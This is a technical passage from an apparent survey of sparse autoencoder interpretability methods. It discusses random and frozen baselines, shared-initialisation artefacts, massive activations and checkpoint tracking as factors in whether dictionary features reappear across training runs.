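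This kind of baseline is especially important for dictionaries of attention outputs, because the output projection concentrates the outputs' variance in fewer directions. Active subspace initialisation has a similar effect because it starts the dictionaries in a shared subspace. For two untrained dictionaries of 32,768 features each, the expected best similarity is 0.150 when the features start in the same 768 of 4,096 dimensions, compared with 0.065 for ordinary random starts. The random directions for the baseline should therefore come from that subspace too.

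The covariance baseline leaves out SAE training. To include it, a researcher can generate normally distributed vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations, then fit the anchor and refits to those vectors. The vectors contain no sparse features, so any agreement comes from the covariance and the training procedure.

### Dictionaries of untrained transformers

Text has a sparse structure of its own, since most words are rare and each position holds only one token. A dictionary could find that structure even in a transformer that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted TopK dictionaries to each trained model and to three randomised versions of it:

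- The model at its original starting weights, before any training.
- A model with all weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings left in place.

They also ran the trained model on meaningless input, giving each occurrence of a token a new random vector so that no word had a consistent representation.

They then scored automatic explanations of 100 features per dictionary, much as Paulo and Belrose did. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the meaningless input were near chance. In small models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

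Heap and colleagues offer a simple reason why randomised models might score well. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives another sparse sum with the same activations:

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad xW = \sum_i f_i\, (d_i W).$$

A random layer therefore changes the directions but doesn't remove the sparsity. In toy experiments, random networks with a ReLU layer seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects dominates in transformers.

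The features did differ in how many tokens they responded to, which Heap and colleagues measured by the entropy of each feature's activation across the vocabulary. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, so features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In randomised models the features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average interpretability score isn't evidence that SAEs learn something from training, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from it.

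Gerasimov and colleagues ran the same kind of control for stability by fitting dictionaries to a randomly initialised GPT-2 with the SAE settings they used for the trained model. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, the trained model kept a large share of stable features, while in the random model that share collapsed, leaving mostly unstable features. Automatic explanations of the random model's features could still score highly. The reappearance rate therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which interpretability scores could fail to do.

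This is the best evidence so far that agreement between refits depends on what the transformer learned, and doesn't follow automatically from training an SAE on text. However, it comes from the residual stream of one small model, and the collapse has more than one possible explanation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but the study's main dictionaries had only 16,384 features. If features of the random model mostly stand for single tokens, different runs may cover different tokens and therefore disagree, even though the token directions are well defined.

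The interpretability scores in these two studies shouldn't be compared directly. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested four scoring methods on two models and found that the scores depend on the scoring setup as well as on the features. A trained model and its random control therefore need to be scored with the same texts, prompts and scoring model.

For attention heads, a fully random transformer may be too weak a baseline. Transformers usually start with small weights, which give small dot products between queries and keys and therefore nearly equal attention weights. A head that attends equally to 200 tokens outputs the average of 200 value vectors. If each token has 20 active features, up to 4,000 features contribute to that average, so the output is much less sparse. In the residual stream, by contrast, each token's own embedding passes straight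 through. A dictionary of head outputs could therefore look much more stable in the trained model simply because trained heads attend to fewer tokens.

A stricter control keeps the trained model's attention weights and replaces only the value matrices with random ones of the same size and variance. The heads still move information between the right tokens, but they no longer select which information to move. If features reappear as often as in the trained model, their stability comes from the input and the attention pattern, not from the learned value matrices. Randomising a whole attention layer while leaving the earlier layers intact tests more broadly whether anything the layer learned affects stability.

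### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

An SAE learns both what its features write and when they fire. Korznikov and colleagues prevented it from learning one of these properly, and compared the results with fully trained SAEs:

- With a **frozen decoder**, the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- With a **frozen encoder**, the encoder directions stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
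- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, each feature direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

Besides reconstruction, Korznikov and colleagues compared the SAEs on three kinds of benchmark. For interpretability, they scored automatic explanations of the features, as Heap and colleagues did. For sparse probing, they picked the single feature that best indicated a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately it classified new examples. For causal editing, they transferred some feature activations from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris.

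For BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best frozen SAEs came close to the trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The best frozen variant differed from one benchmark to another.

| Variant | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
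| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, drawn from covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, drawn uniformly | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, drawn uniformly | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder that did best on sparse probing did badly on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Interpretability also depended on what was frozen. The soft-frozen SAE had a high average score, but with a frozen encoder only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds per variant, the remaining comparisons may have missed some real differences. Frozen SAEs therefore do not fully match trained ones, but the gaps are surprisingly small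 given how much of each frozen SAE is random.

One reason is that, among 73,728 features, some will line up with a concept like sentiment by chance, and sparse probing picks out exactly those. The benchmarks may also be too insensitive. On layer 19 of the same model, every variant scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on causal editing, so the test could hardly have separated good dictionaries from bad ones there. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests that Korznikov and colleagues also drew on. Two of SAEBench's metrics failed several checks, and the others were noisier and worse at telling dictionaries apart than researchers had assumed. The audit supports the warning against relying on these scores, but it also means that a near-tie with a frozen baseline doesn't prove that the trained SAE learned nothing.

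Korznikov and colleagues also tested fully trained SAEs on synthetic data, where the true features were known. They created 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 had a match above 0.8. Random directions would give an average best match of about 0.36, well below that threshold.

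When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of which were among the most frequent features. TopK's advantage may be specific to synthetic data, because on Gemma-2-2B its frozen variants were again competitive with the trained version.

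### What frozen baselines imply about stability

Korznikov and colleagues measured benchmark scores and feature recovery but not agreement between refits, so their results don't show that trained dictionaries are unstable. We can still work out how a soft-frozen dictionary would do in a stability test, because the constraint limits how far its features can move.

Suppose two soft-frozen dictionaries start from different random directions, and both try to learn the same true feature. With 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, the nearest starting direction in each dictionary has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with the true feature. After moving as far toward it as the constraint allows, each has a similarity of about

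$$0.8 \times 0.09 + 0.6 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.09^2} \approx 0.67.$$

The rest of each vector comes from its own, unrelated random start, so the similarity between the two learned directions is only about $0.67^2 \approx 0.45$, well below the 0.7 threshold. A soft-frozen dictionary can therefore match a trained one on causal editing even though its features almost never reappear.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried a tighter constraint, which kept each direction's similarity to its starting direction at or above 0.95. By the same calculation, the agreement between two such dictionaries would fall to about 0.16. The dictionaries' causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and their sparse probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. A high benchmark score is therefore no substitute for testing whether features reappear across independent starts, a test that frozen dictionaries can't pass.

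That holds only if the starting directions are independent. Two frozen decoders with the same starting directions would agree perfectly without learning anything, and some of the agreement between trained SAEs can also come from shared starting directions. In a JumpReLU SAE that Korznikov and colleagues followed during training, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions had barely moved. Dead features that never receive an update keep their starting directions exactly. Refits on new data therefore also need new initial weights.

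A frozen encoder can also serve as a stability baseline. Its features fire on arbitrary patterns, but the decoder is still trained on the data, and two runs may pull their decoder directions toward the same high-variance directions. For a single feature with encoder direction $e$ and normally distributed activations, the best decoder direction points along $\Sigma e$. In the earlier example with 100 high-variance dimensions, the best similarity between two sets of such directions would average about 0.37, compared with 0.24 for directions drawn from the covariance. Interactions between features will change the exact number, so a researcher should measure it by training several frozen-encoder dictionaries on the same attention site. This takes as much compute as the same number of ordinary refits, but it shows how much decoder agreement can arise when the SAE can't learn which patterns its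 features detect.

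## When stability scores mislead

Two dictionaries can have a stability score far above every random baseline just because their training runs started from the same directions. They can also score close to zero when both runs found the same region of activation space but divided it differently. A researcher who relies on the score would keep features left over from initialization in the first case and discard real structure in the second. The evidence for both cases comes from residual streams and vision models, so applying it to attention heads is an extrapolation.

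### Runs that start from the same directions

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed a type of SAE meant to cure instability. They had trained TopK dictionaries on the vision model DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. The best one-to-one matching gave an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, even after 250 million tokens. Their remedy builds every feature from the data:

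$$D = WC, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1.$$

The rows of $C$ are representative activations, and each row of $D$ is a feature formed as a weighted average of them. An archetypal SAE's features must therefore lie within the convex hull of the data, the region the data enclose, whereas an ordinary SAE can place features anywhere. A relaxed version lets each feature move a limited distance outside the hull. Fel and colleagues reported that this made the dictionaries about as stable as those from older dictionary-learning methods, without losing reconstruction quality.

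In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute the stability to the runs' shared starting point. The method finds the rows of $C$ by k-means clustering, which groups similar activations and takes the centre of each group, and every run uses the same centres. Training starts with $W$ as the identity matrix, so $D = C$ before the first step. The runs differ in their encoder weights and data order, but they all start with the same decoder directions, which the stability score compares.

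Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability from stabilisation. Two runs are stable if they agree at the end of training, and they stabilise if they start from different directions and move toward each other. Only stabilisation shows that the data lead training toward particular features. We have to measure the distance between the runs over time to see it.

They did this for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, measuring distance as one minus the average nearest-neighbour similarity. Ordinary TopK dictionaries with random starts began about 0.87 apart, as estimated by the random-direction formula, and ended about 0.17 apart after 50 million tokens. Archetypal dictionaries with the shared start stayed at zero. With random starts, they began at 0.88 and ended at about 0.35, so the archetypal constraint appeared to slow convergence.

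In a second experiment, Brzozowski and Chung started ordinary TopK dictionaries from the same cluster centres, without the convex-hull constraint. The table shows the distance between two runs under one-to-one matching and the explained variance (EV).

| Dictionary | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: EV | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
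| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Dictionaries trained from the same starting point agreed more closely without the archetypal constraint than with it. On text, archetypal dictionaries were only slightly more alike than ordinary ones trained from random starting points, and they explained much less of the variance.

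These experiments cover one class of images and one layer of one language model, and Brzozowski and Chung didn't search for better settings. The archetypal dictionaries might also catch up with longer training. The results show that the original comparison can't establish that the constraint stabilises dictionaries, though it may still help in some cases. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether it helps dictionaries recover a classifier's directions or separate mixed images, which Fel and colleagues also tested. Gerasimov and colleagues left archetypal SAEs out of their own comparison because they couldn't get competitive reconstruction on text.

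A fixed starting point is still useful because it lets two research groups rebuild nearly the same dictionary. But as with the singular vectors of a query-key matrix, getting the same directions twice from the same starting point isn't evidence that they mean anything.

To check for this, one can compute the distance between refits before the first training step. If it is close to zero, their final agreement isn't evidence of convergence. Active subspace initialisation starts every attention dictionary in the same subspace, but it is much less of a problem because the directions within that subspace are random. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features in the earlier example start about 0.85 apart, so they must still move much closer together to agree.

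### Activations that lie far from the origin

Cosine similarity measures angles as seen from the origin. If all the activations lie far from the origin on one side, any two of them point in roughly the same direction, just as two stars in a distant galaxy appear close together from Earth.

Suppose each feature is the sum of a common offset $\mu$ and an individual part $u_i$. If the individual parts all have length $\lVert u \rVert$ and are at right angles to the offset, two features whose individual parts have a cosine similarity of $c$ have an overall similarity of

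$$\cos = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + c\,\lVert u \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

Brzozowski and Chung found that different cluster centres in Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.362, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. For DINOv2, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001. By the formula, unrelated features reach a similarity of 0.362 when the offset is three quarters as long as the individual parts. With that offset, two features whose individual parts have a similarity of 0.53 would pass the usual 0.7 threshold. Unrelated features would pass if the offset were slightly more than one and a half times as long as the individual parts.

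Archetypal dictionaries are especially vulnerable because their features are averages of activations and so include the offset. In an ordinary SAE, the decoder bias can absorb it. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised each coordinate, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. The published scores may have come from other code, so it remains unclear whether the offset inflated them.

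We can check for this problem by averaging the cosine similarity between different features of the same dictionary. An average well above zero suggests a shared offset, which we can remove by subtracting the mean activation before fitting. Brzozowski and Chung advise against also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, because the coordinates of the residual stream, like those of head outputs, are arbitrary.

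### Copies of the same feature

Duplicated features can inflate the share of features that reappear in a refit. Suppose an anchor dictionary has 50 near-copies of one direction and 50 other, distinct features. A refit contains the copied direction once and 10 of the others. With nearest-neighbour matching, 60 of the 100 anchor features reappear, because all 50 copies match the same refit feature. But the anchor has only 51 distinct directions, and the refit contains 11 of them, or 22%.

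We can remove duplicates by going through the anchor's features in order and keeping a feature only if its similarity to every feature already kept is below 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues used this rule to combine features from several runs. If we then compute the reappearance rate on the remaining features, each direction counts roughly once.

Duplicates don't seem to have distorted the published scores much, since Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches with one-to-one matching. In Delisle and Tan's *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of GPT-2's most important features that reappeared changed by less than 0.3 percentage points under one-to-one matching.

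### One direction that dominates the variance

Massive activations are very large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, at a few tokens. Early MLP layers write them, and they help create attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content. Because of massive activations, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

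This makes explained variance look better than it is. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$1 - \mathrm{EV} \approx (1 - w_1)(1 - \mathrm{EV}_{\text{rest}}),$$

where $\mathrm{EV}_{\text{rest}}$ is the explained variance outside PC1. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

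PC1 also makes the most important features look unstable. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each feature to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

A small example shows how this happens. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction, and suppose an activation is $10v$. One run could reconstruct it with two features, one on each side of $v$:

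$$d_{\pm} = 0.5\,v \pm 0.87\,u, \qquad 10\,d_+ + 10\,d_- = 10\,v.$$

The direction $u$ is at right angles to $v$, and the two contributions along $u$ cancel. Another run can do the same with a direction $u'$ at right angles to both $u$ and $v$. Every feature in the first run then has a similarity of at most 0.25 to every feature in the second, although both runs reconstruct the activation exactly. Setting $d_+$ to zero also removes the cancellation and leaves an error of length 8.7 along $u$, where the activation has no component. Part of the damage from the ablation therefore comes from how the dictionary split PC1.

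In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top 50 features that lay outside PC1. This did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole features.

An L1 penalty discourages this kind of splitting because the pair needs a total activation of 20, compared with 10 for a single feature along $v$. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to GPT-2's TopK dictionaries, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. This supports Gerasimov's suggestion that the penalty itself makes dictionaries more stable. But the number of features partly aligned with PC1 rose from about 65 to 1,307 per dictionary, so the penalty didn't simply replace these features with one aligned feature. Most of them now matched across runs.

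The simplest check is to measure PC1's share of the variance. If it is large, we should report explained variance outside PC1 and leave features aligned with PC1 out of importance rankings. Delisle and Tan excluded features whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 was at least 0.01. This removed fewer than 4% of the live features in each model, and at least 77.5% of the top 50 remaining features had a match. Their cut-off needs adjusting for a dictionary of a single 64-dimensional head, because it would exclude about four in ten random directions there.

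Retraining with PC1 removed from the input and added back to the output gave similar improvements. But the share of all features that matched stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the instability at the top of the ranking but not the general disagreement between dictionaries. For attention heads, these results matter most for query-key features, because those features come from residual-stream dictionaries.

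### Different axes in the same plane

Suppose part of the activations lies in a plane within a 768-dimensional space. The anchor dictionary has three features in that plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and a refit has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can represent every point in the plane as a weighted sum of two neighbouring features, with nonnegative feature activations as the weights.

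| | $b_1$ (60°) | $b_2$ (180°) | $b_3$ (300°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ (0°) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ (120°) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| $a_3$ (240°) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best similarity for each anchor feature is 0.5, so none of the three reappears at a threshold of 0.7. PW-MCC, which ignores signs, gives a perfect score of 1 because each anchor feature has an exact opposite in the refit. Neither result shows that the two runs found the same plane but different features.

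To detect this, we can measure how much of the refit's features lies in the anchor's subspace. Let $P$ be the projection onto the $r$-dimensional subspace that the anchor's features span, and let $d'_1, \dots, d'_n$ be the refit's features. The overlap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert P d'_j \rVert^2,$$

which is 1 in the example. Random directions would give an average of $r/d = 2/768$, or about 0.003. If the refit's features were tilted 20 degrees out of the plane, their best similarities would fall to 0.47, but the overlap would still be 0.88.

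Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2's residual stream. The effective rank of the unstable features was 59% to 65% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. The leading singular directions of one run's unstable features captured the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those runs' own singular directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their decoder directions in one run worked about equally well on other runs.

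A test of the explanation used synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty were unrestricted, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. The 80 unrestricted features reappeared in nearly every refit, while the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. The unstable features still spanned subspaces that were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

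Rotation within the plane can't fully explain that low rate. If a refit had 20 features spread randomly around the plane, nearly every anchor feature in the plane would have a match within 45 degrees, which means a similarity of at least 0.7. The learned features probably also mix directions in the plane with directions outside it. Gerasimov and colleagues stress that their model shows one way instability can arise and doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

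Unstable directions can also be useful for reconstruction. In another experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the features that reappeared most often across many runs, then trained it for about 2 million more tokens. Its explained variance came close to the original dictionary's, but some features moved toward directions with lower reappearance rates.

Overlap between large groups of features needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. About 1,600 unstable features can span all 768 dimensions of a space, in which case their full subspaces would overlap perfectly by chance, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the leading singular directions. Delisle and Tan measured the overlap between groups of features that were unusually well aligned with PC1. In GPT-2, where the anchor's group spanned 455 of 768 dimensions, the overlap was 0.68, not far above the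 0.59 expected by chance. The overlap of 0.36 in Qwen-2.5-7B was much stronger evidence, because chance would give 0.04. A baseline with matched covariance is again safer than one with uniform random directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that their low-rank regions may reflect the low effective rank of attention outputs. If so, attention dictionaries may be especially prone to this ambiguity. When the subspace reappears but its features don't, it makes sense to keep and test the whole subspace rather than build an explanation on any one of its axes.

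### Split features and rare features

A feature can also fail to reappear because another run divided it into several narrower features. One dictionary might have a single feature for numbers, while another has separate features for years, prices and page numbers. This is called feature splitting, and Song and colleagues list it among the possible causes of disagreement between runs.

If a broad feature is an equal mix of $n$ narrower features at right angles to each other, its similarity to each of them is $1/\sqrt n$. A split into two gives 0.71, which just passes the usual threshold. A split into three gives 0.58, which fails even though the three narrower features together reproduce the broad one exactly.

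To detect a split, we can try to reconstruct the missing anchor feature as a positive combination of two or three refit features. This search needs its own baseline because three directions always fit better than one. With 16,384 random features in 768 dimensions, the best three would reach a similarity of about 0.25. The broad feature should also fire when any of the narrower ones fires, and rarely otherwise. If both checks succeed, both runs found the pattern and differ only in how finely they divide it.

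Rare features have a different problem, because frequent ones take up a disproportionate share of the dictionary. In Song and colleagues' synthetic data, the number of dictionary entries for a group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power of 1.34, so a group that appeared twice as often had about 2.5 times as many entries.

In Pythia-160M, the effect extends beyond the rarest features. The average similarity between matched features was 0.74 for those that fired 2 to 54 times per million tokens, 0.84 for those that fired up to 1,200 times, and 0.89 for those that fired up to 27,000 times. A rare feature's score should therefore be compared with the scores of other features that fire about as often.

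A larger dictionary or more training data may help if a feature is unstable only because it is rare. But when Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

Most low similarities probably reflect real differences. Song and colleagues had a language model describe matched features and rate how similar the descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. A researcher who wants to keep a feature despite its low score therefore needs positive evidence of a shared subspace or a split.

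### Reproducible features that the model doesn't use

Song and colleagues warn that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness, which means that an explanation reflects what the model computes. Suppose a head copies names from earlier in the text, and its value vectors may also contain a direction that marks capital letters. Refitting a dictionary to the head's output would recover that direction every time because it is present in the output, even if no later layer uses it.

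An ablation can test whether the model uses the feature. For a dictionary of concatenated head outputs, we can subtract the feature's contribution $f_i(z_t)\,d_i$ from the original $z_t$ and measure how the model's predictions change. This leaves the rest of $z_t$ intact, including the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Subtracting a random vector of the same norm at the same tokens gives a baseline. For rare features, the test should use texts in which the feature fires.

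A stability score can depend on how features are ablated. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan also ranked features by replacing each activation with a random value from the same feature, including zeros. Only 4% of the top 50 had a match in another run. The share was 83% when they replaced only active values and drew only positive replacements. If a feature seems important under one rule but not the other, the ablation may be measuring the effect of breaking a cancellation between features. Removing related features together can help reveal this.

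Delisle and Tan also tested whether more reproducible features gave better control over the model. They changed the activations of five of the top 50 features to switch the model between "is" and "are". They counted an edit as successful only if a matching change to a noun other than the subject had no effect. With the original ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Leaving out the features aligned with PC1 made the selected features more reproducible and raised the success rate to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively.

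A narrower check is whether two features with matching directions also fire on the same tokens in held-out text, which neither dictionary saw in training. Suppose the anchor feature fires on 1,000 of a million held-out tokens and its match fires on 1,200, with 800 in common. They overlap on 800 of the 1,400 tokens where at least one fires, or 57%, whereas independent firing would give about one token in common. If the overlap is low, the two features write the same direction in different circumstances, and an explanation of when one fires doesn't apply to the other. A high overlap makes it less likely that the feature depends on a few training texts, but showing that the model uses the feature still requires an ablation.

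## Testing consistency across training checkpoints

A feature can also fail to reappear because training stopped too early. Comparing dictionary checkpoints shows whether the dictionary trained for long enough, and comparing model checkpoints shows whether a feature persists while the transformer is still learning. The studies that tracked features across model checkpoints used the residual stream or the model's output weights. Only the query-key results below concern attention heads.

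### Has the dictionary trained long enough?

Liu measured the agreement between dictionaries of the arithmetic transformer as the dictionaries trained. By epoch 20 (20 passes through the training data), reconstruction had stopped improving, but the dictionaries agreed no better than random ones. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73. Anyone who stopped training when the reconstruction error levelled off would have concluded that the features were arbitrary.

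Short training also made the stability of Liu's dictionaries for Pythia-410M falsely appear to depend on how many features they had relative to the effective rank of the activations. After enough training, dictionaries with 1.3 to 10 times as many features as the effective rank all reached about the same stability, measured as a multiple of chance.

A variation on the circle example suggests why reconstruction can settle before the features do. Suppose 90% of the points are spread around the circle and 10% lie on the horizontal and vertical axes. Dictionary A, with its features on the axes, and dictionary B, turned by 45 degrees, still reconstruct every point exactly. Their average total activations are 1.25 and 1.29, so the L1 penalty is only about 3% lower for A. Any rotation can remove the large reconstruction error, but training may take much longer to choose between rotations because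 the choice depends on this small difference. Liu's TopK result needs a slightly different explanation, since the choice there would have to depend on small differences in reconstruction error.

Agreement measured partway through training can also overstate the final result. When Liu reinitialised dead features during training, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of dictionaries trained without this step. The jump may have occurred because revived features copied their directions from badly reconstructed inputs, as in the method of Bricken and colleagues. Two runs that reconstruct the same inputs badly would then add similar directions at about the same time.

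Longer training doesn't make every feature reproducible. In the data sweep by Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. The remaining instability needs another explanation, such as different axes in a shared subspace.

A test of dictionary training can follow four steps:

1. Train at least two dictionaries from independent random starts, and save both each time the number of training steps doubles.
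2. At each save, measure the agreement between the live features of the two dictionaries and compare it with the random baseline.
3. Measure how far each dictionary's features have moved since its previous save.
4. Stop when the last doubling has raised agreement by less than a margin chosen in advance.

Suppose agreement at four successive checkpoints is 0.40, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.65. The gains are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05, each about two thirds of the one before. If that pattern continued, agreement would rise by roughly another 0.1, so the run is too short even if its reconstruction error is flat.

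Step 3 can't replace step 2. Most training runs lower the learning rate toward the end, so features stop changing whether or not the two runs have converged. For the same reason, a checkpoint from the middle of a long run isn't equivalent to a finished run of half the length. The final decision should rest on complete runs, for example one pair trained for the planned number of steps and another for twice as many. It is still unknown whether attention dictionaries need longer training than others, but their many dead features make the peak at epoch 10 a particular concern.

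### Three ways to follow a feature as the transformer learns

One way to test consistency is to fit a new dictionary at every model checkpoint and then match the features. This assumes that each dictionary will contain a feature whenever the transformer has it. If that assumption fails, ordinary variation between fits looks like change in the model. Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, fitted separate TopK dictionaries to six checkpoints of a model with 1.8 billion parameters, from step 10 to step 988,240. They compared the checkpoints without tracking individual features. A forum post, *sparse features through time*, reports that features were successfully matched between dictionaries from different Pythia-70M checkpoints, and that simpler features appeared earlier.

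A researcher can instead fit one dictionary, usually to the final checkpoint, and apply it to all the others. This removes the noise from refitting, so any change in a feature's activation comes from the transformer. But the comparison is reliable only if features keep their directions, and a dictionary fit to the final checkpoint misses features that vanished earlier. Suppose a feature fires when the input's component along its direction exceeds 0.6. At an early checkpoint, the transformer writes the same feature with strength 1, but 60 degrees away from the final direction. The component is then 0.5, so the feature doesn't fire and looks absent.

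*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches in a method called SAE-Track. It starts each dictionary after the first from the previous checkpoint's dictionary and trains it on the new activations. For Pythia-410M, the first dictionary took 300 million tokens of training and each later one took at most 15 million. Features for single tokens existed from the start, while features for broader concepts formed gradually. Many features' directions kept drifting after their meanings had settled.

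SAE-Track starts each dictionary from the previous one, so a feature may persist partly because the next run inherited it. Archetypal dictionaries have the same shared-start problem. Xu and colleagues also ran the series backwards from the final checkpoint and found similar patterns. This makes it unlikely that early features had used up the space that later ones needed, but the backward runs inherit their features too. At the final checkpoint, the tracked dictionary resembled an independently trained one in loss, explained variance and L0, but these can match even when the features differ. Xu and colleagues say that SAE-Track is a tool for studying training and doesn't enforce strict tracking.

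A crosscoder puts all checkpoints into one dictionary. Let $x^c$ be the activation at checkpoint $c$ for a given token in a given text. The crosscoder reads all these versions at once and rebuilds each with its own decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c W_e^c\, x^c + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^c = b_d^c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^c.$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the activations sparse, as in an ordinary SAE. The activation $f_i$ is the same for all checkpoints, so no matching is necessary. The decoder directions $d_i^c$ can differ in both direction and length, and the length shows how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

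$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{2} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{1} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{2} \rVert}.$$

A value near 0 means the feature belongs to the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs to the second, and a value near 0.5 means both checkpoints share it.

Because the activation is shared, the crosscoder's main assumption is that a feature responds to the same tokens throughout training. Xu and colleagues describe a feature that violates this assumption. At the first checkpoint it fired on the word "firm" in any sense, but by the last it fired only when the word meant a company. A crosscoder would have to split such a feature in two or describe one of its stages badly.

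### What separate dictionaries found

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, fitted independent TopK dictionaries to four residual stream layers in each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints: steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. To match features between neighbouring checkpoints, they recorded when each feature fired on the same 20,000 tokens and found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5 and linked them into chains.

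A persistent carrier is a feature whose chain covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 persistent carriers and Pythia-410M had 49. Of these, 73% in Pythia-160M and 59% in Pythia-410M already existed at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

To test whether these features matter, Stecher and colleagues ablated all the carriers in a model at once. They compared the result with that of ablating two other groups of about the same size, using a hierarchy in which a broad feature sits above narrower ones that fire on a subset of its tokens. The table shows the increase in the model's loss, with 95% intervals.

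| Features ablated | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Same level of the hierarchy, but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

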